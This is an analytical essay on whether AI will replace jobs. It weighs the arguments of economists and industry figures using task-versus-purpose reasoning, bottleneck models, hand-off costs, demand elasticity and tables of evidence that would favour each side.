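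The distinction between task and purpose explains how a job can survive the loss of a task, but workers can also lose their jobs while the purpose remains. Phone networks still connect callers, yet the number of US telephone operators fell by 90 percent between 1999 and 2018. Huang's argument therefore depends on a claim about demand, namely that there is a backlog of work. He has also conceded that some jobs will disappear altogether.

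Forecasters may also underestimate what other people do all day. In *A meeting a day keeps the robots away*, a Financial Times column, O'Connor (2026) makes this objection to Suleyman's February forecast. Lawyers appear in court and project managers visit sites. O'Connor also cites a Norwegian study in which meetings took up 12 percent of working hours. In meetings, people persuade each other and share knowledge that nobody has written down. The study found that firms with high revenue and high pay spent more on meetings, although such firms can also best afford them.

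Meetings alone would not protect many jobs, because if AI did everything else, output would have to grow more than eightfold to keep everyone employed. Many meetings also happen only because many people are working on the same thing. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who may need to agree, while a team of two has one.

O'Connor replies that AI could increase the need for coordination, because more output means more decisions. She cites the accounting firm PwC, which analysed a billion job advertisements and found that employers filling the entry-level jobs most exposed to AI increasingly asked for management, planning and teamwork. But knowledge that is now unwritten may come to be recorded. Her November column, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026), describes AI systems that listen to every meeting and chat, and growing pressure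 on staff to communicate in ways that AI can use.

Aaron Levie, who runs the document-storage company Box, thinks people see AI's mistakes in their own work but overlook them in everyone else's. In Platformer's *The best argument I've heard for why AI won't take your job*, a May 2026 interview, he says that a person who gets AI to write an app or a tax return has done only the first 80 percent of the job, and that the value lies in the other 20 percent, as when an accountant asks about the three things the client forgot to mention. According to Angelo (2026), Levie thinks chief executives are especially likely to make this mistake because they are "sufficiently distant from the last mile of work".

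Even if the last 20 percent of a job is valuable, it can require far fewer people than the whole job did. Levie responds that customers ask for more once they know what is possible, so the 90 percent of a job that AI has automated soon becomes only half of it. Suppose AI does 90 hours of a 100-hour job. If those 90 hours become half of a larger job, that job takes 180 hours and people do the other 90, so the firm needs nearly as many staff as before.

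The formula gives a much worse result because it assumes that AI does the same share of the added work as of the original work, which would leave people only 18 of the 180 hours. In Levie's own example, he was about to visit a region and used AI to list its top 50 companies and their chief information officers. That took at most half an hour, and he then spent two hours emailing them. AI had created two hours of work for him, but an AI agent could have written many of those emails.

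Levie also has an interest in the question, since Box charges its customers partly by the number of people who use its software. James Manyika is a senior vice president at Google, which sells AI, but he previously studied automation for years at the consulting firm McKinsey. In Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*, he says AI could automate 90 percent or more of the tasks in under 10 percent of US occupations. He found roughly the same a decade ago, although AI can now do many more individual tasks. He explains that people often have to do tasks in combination, so the slowest one determines how fast the work gets done.

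Manyika's 90 percent threshold is high enough to exclude an occupation in which AI could do 80 percent of the work, even though that occupation would lose four fifths of its jobs if demand stayed fixed. He also offers to bet against anyone who predicts that half of all jobs will vanish within two years. He would probably win, but Amodei's forecast is narrower and slower, covering half of entry-level office jobs over one to five years.

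### Models in which the remaining tasks become more valuable

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model work in which one badly done task can ruin the whole, so they multiply the tasks' quality levels together instead of adding them. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Each worker in the model has a fixed amount of time to divide between tasks.

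Suppose a lawyer spends half her day on research and half on strategy, the quality of each equals the share of the day she gives it, and the quality of her advice is the two multiplied together, 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If AI does the research as well as she did, she can spend the whole day on strategy and raise its quality to 1, which improves the advice to 0.5. If AI were only half as good at research, the advice would still be as good as before. To take over strategy as well without lowering the quality of the advice, AI would have to do it at a quality of 1, twice as well as she did when she split her day.

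Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise while only some of their tasks are automated, and that exposure measures that add up tasks overstate job losses. Automating one task also changes the value of automating the others, so firms may automate nothing for years and then several tasks at once.

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans acknowledges that better work does not guarantee as many jobs. If AI does 90 percent of a lawyer's work, there may be less work for lawyers and fewer of them. He also draws on research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on how the effects of automation depend on which tasks it takes over. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine entries, the remaining work needs more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay can rise while employment falls. If it takes over the most skilled part of a job, more people can do the rest, so employment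 can rise while pay falls.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) separates doing a piece of work from judging it. In its example, a 10 percent fall in the human labour needed to do the work cuts total labour by 7.5 percent in one occupation and by 5.7 percent in another, where judging takes up more of the job. These figures assume that output stays constant. The model also assumes that people will always do some of the judging, which someone who expects mass job loss would dispute.

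### Why firms may be slow to use what AI can do

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology". They accept that it could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, but expect it to change the economy only as fast as people and organisations can adapt. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference divide this process into invention, innovation (turning methods into products), early adoption and adaptation, and benchmarks measure only the first stage.

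Four things slow the later stages. When AI is right 95 percent of the time, someone still has to find the errors in the other 5 percent. Checking takes skilled people's time, so code review can become a bottleneck when AI writes the code. The law reserves some decisions for a licensed person, as in radiology. Finally, firms often gain little until they reorganise. Factory owners who replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor saw little benefit, and it took decades for most factories to adopt layouts suited to many small motors.

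The slides also show that access to AI can far exceed its use. About 40 percent of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan estimates that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about a quarter more productive. These figures are about two years old, so use is probably higher now.

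Narayanan gave the latest version of his argument at a machine learning conference in Seoul on 9 July 2026. He said that it holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. He also advised his audience that someone who expects AI to replace people might try to get rich quickly, while someone who expects it to amplify people's abilities should build skills now. He warned that a person who wrongly takes the first path would waste the best years for learning. His warning is not evidence that AI will amplify people's work, and a student who wrongly takes the second path could spend those years on skills that AI then takes over.

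Narayanan concedes more about tasks than Huang or Levie do. In an interview quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he says that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely, but that people will keep the work in between, such as figuring out what to do next, because of "unknown unknowns". His claim about tasks is close to Suleyman's forecast without a date, but he does not expect the jobs to disappear.

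He also thought that people would keep "things that maybe have never been done before". Four months later, as Understanding AI reported, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The next day, the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct. Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, but Riemann had stated it precisely in 1859. Novelty alone does not seem to protect work from AI. People may keep work on vaguely defined problems for longer, but only while firms choose to leave it to them.

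### Why the protection may fail

The first threat is AI agents that can do a whole project. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a job as a sequence of steps in which each hand-off between a person and AI has a cost. It reports that the order of the steps already affects how firms use AI, and predicts that this will matter more as AI becomes reliable enough to do longer sequences of steps.

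Suppose a job has ten steps of an hour each, and AI can do all of them except the fourth and the seventh. AI then works in three separate runs. If a person does the other two steps and spends half an hour per run briefing the AI and checking its work, the job takes her three and a half hours instead of ten. The table shows what happens as AI learns the missing steps.

| Steps AI cannot do | Runs of AI work | Person's time | Growth in output needed to keep employment steady |
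|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth and seventh | 3 | 3.5 hours | 2.9 times |
| Seventh | 2 | 2 hours | 5 times |
| None | 1 | 0.5 hours | 20 times |

Each step that AI can't yet do takes an hour, but when AI learns one, it saves an hour and a half because a hand-off disappears too. Bottlenecks can therefore protect jobs well until AI learns to do them, and then the protection can disappear quickly. Manyika says that in 2017 AI could reliably do tasks of about a minute or less, and that it can now do some that last more than four hours.

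AI may also do the new work that a growing economy creates. Manyika is reassured by research by Autor and others that, as he recalls, shows about 60 percent of today's jobs did not exist in 1945. Earlier machines each did a limited range of tasks, so people could move to tasks that the machines could not do. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the University of Virginia economist Korinek (2024) describes AI that is advancing towards doing all the thinking that people can do, "including new tasks that don't even exist yet". If AI gets that far, it will also do the extra 90 hours of work in Levie's larger job, and past job creation will be a poor guide to the future.

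In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, a Yale economist who advises Anthropic, assumes that AI can do all valuable work given enough computation, and that the supply of computation keeps growing. He calls work "bottleneck" if growth cannot continue without it, such as producing energy or advancing science, and calls other work, such as hospitality and the arts, "supplementary". In his model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too, and some supplementary work may be left to people.

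People still earn wages in this economy, but computation sets a ceiling on them:

highest wage = A × C

If AI can do a worker's most demanding task, the worker's pay is limited to what the computation needed for that task could produce elsewhere. If an hour of a bookkeeper's work would take computation that could otherwise produce $30 of goods, nobody will pay a bookkeeper more than $30 an hour. This limit does not rise as the economy grows, so wages shrink towards zero as a share of income. If the economy had 99 times as much computation as it would take to replace every worker, wages would be at most 1 percent of income.

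Restrepo argues that total wages would still be at least as high as before AI arrived, because workers could always set up an area without AI and produce what they used to. In a competitive economy, they must therefore earn at least as much outside it. This assumes that computation and labour are the only scarce resources. If AI firms bid up the price of land and energy, workers in that area might not be able to afford them. The result also applies to workers as a whole, so some could be much poorer.

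Restrepo's model assumes that everyone finds work at some wage, so it does not predict mass unemployment. Its results are closer to Hinton's warning about a gap between rich and poor. In the model, if computation is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If computation is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, wages for a skill can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that needed it.

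In a lecture also called *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek expects wages to rise until automation passes some threshold and then collapse. Both economists can be right, because wages could fall far from a peak and still be higher than before AI. Neither result includes a date. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), displaced workers have to search for jobs in other occupations. In its mildest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by about a tenth of a percentage point.

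Software can also spread faster than machinery, since a copy costs almost nothing and needs no factory. But firms still need people to help them use it well. Levie says the fastest-growing role at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic is the engineer who goes into a customer's firm to make AI work there. AI companies would not need so many of these engineers if adoption were easy. But adoption should get faster as the engineers solve the same problems for one customer after another.

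New firms could avoid much of that delay by never hiring the staff. Suppose new accountancy firms need a fifth as many people per client as old ones and win another 10 percent of the market each year. For every 100 jobs at the start, 92 remain after one year and 60 after five, even if no old firm uses AI. The job losses at old firms would appear to come from losing customers rather than from automation. Levie describes something similar in software, where he says a problem that once needed 30 to 50 engineers now needs five to ten. A small firm can therefore take on work that used to require a large one. But a new accountancy firm still has to win clients' trust, and gaining 10 percent of the market a year would be very fast.

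### Which fields could grow fivefold

Output could grow fivefold where many people go without a service because it costs too much. Such growth would be difficult where the amount of work depends on something AI does not change, such as the number of companies that have to file accounts. The table gives rough judgements, not measurements.

| Field | Could output grow fivefold? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
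| Software | Plausible | Banks, carmakers and drug companies have much less good software than they could use |
| Research and data analysis | Plausible | Most organisations study only a little of their data, though laboratory work and trials take time |
| Legal advice | Possible | Many people cannot afford a lawyer, but courts can hear only so many cases |
| Health advice and diagnosis | Possible | Need is large, but insurers and governments limit spending |
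| Marketing | Unlikely in value | Firms can make five times as many advertisements, but people have no more time to look at them |
| Accounting and audit | Unlikely | Most companies need one set of accounts a year |
| Customer support | Unlikely | Customers do not have more problems because help is cheaper |

Software is the most likely field for demand to grow enough to offset automation, and Huang, Levie and Manyika all use it as an example. By Levie's figures, companies would need to start five or six times as many projects to keep the same number of engineers busy. Growth so far looks much smaller, since Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that software releases rose far less than coding activity.

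Prices also fall less when wages are only part of a firm's costs. If wages are 60 percent of a law firm's costs and AI does 80 percent of the labour for free, demand needs an elasticity of about 2.5 to grow fivefold, compared with 1 if wages were the only cost.

Even growth in demand may not create jobs for people. Casey Newton, who runs Platformer, told Levie that he had never had a proper financial analysis of his business until he gave his spreadsheets to Claude. His demand for financial analysis rose, but he did not hire an analyst.

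### What would favour one side or the other

| Disagreement | Evidence that jobs will last | Evidence that they will not |
|---|---|---|
| Do the remaining tasks become more valuable? | Pay and employment both rise in occupations where AI does most of the routine work | Pay falls in those occupations, or rises only because few people are left |
| Can agents remove the bottlenecks? | The share of Google DeepMind's code changes that need a person stays near 88 percent as models improve | The share falls below half within a year or two |
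| Who does the new work? | Employers hire people for new roles such as Eli Lilly's "lab automation software adviser", and keep hiring | The new roles appear in advertisements and vanish once agents can do them |
| Does demand grow enough? | Releases, finished cases or completed audits grow about as fast as labour per unit falls | Output per worker rises and total output barely changes |
| How fast do firms adopt AI? | AI's share of working hours grows by a few points a year | The share doubles every year, and checking takes less time |
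| Do new firms need staff? | New firms hire as many people per dollar of sales as earlier ones did at the same age | They hire far fewer and take customers from older firms |

Some of this evidence could mislead on its own. Rising pay combined with falling employment would fit both sides' arguments, as in Autor and Thompson's example of the accounting clerk. A recession could reduce both sales and hiring, so the test of demand needs several years of data. The comparison between new and old firms is more reliable because a recession affects both, but it will take time for enough new firms to grow. Researchers should also count new firms' contractors and outsourced staff, or a firm that sends its support work to Manila will seem to be using AI for it.
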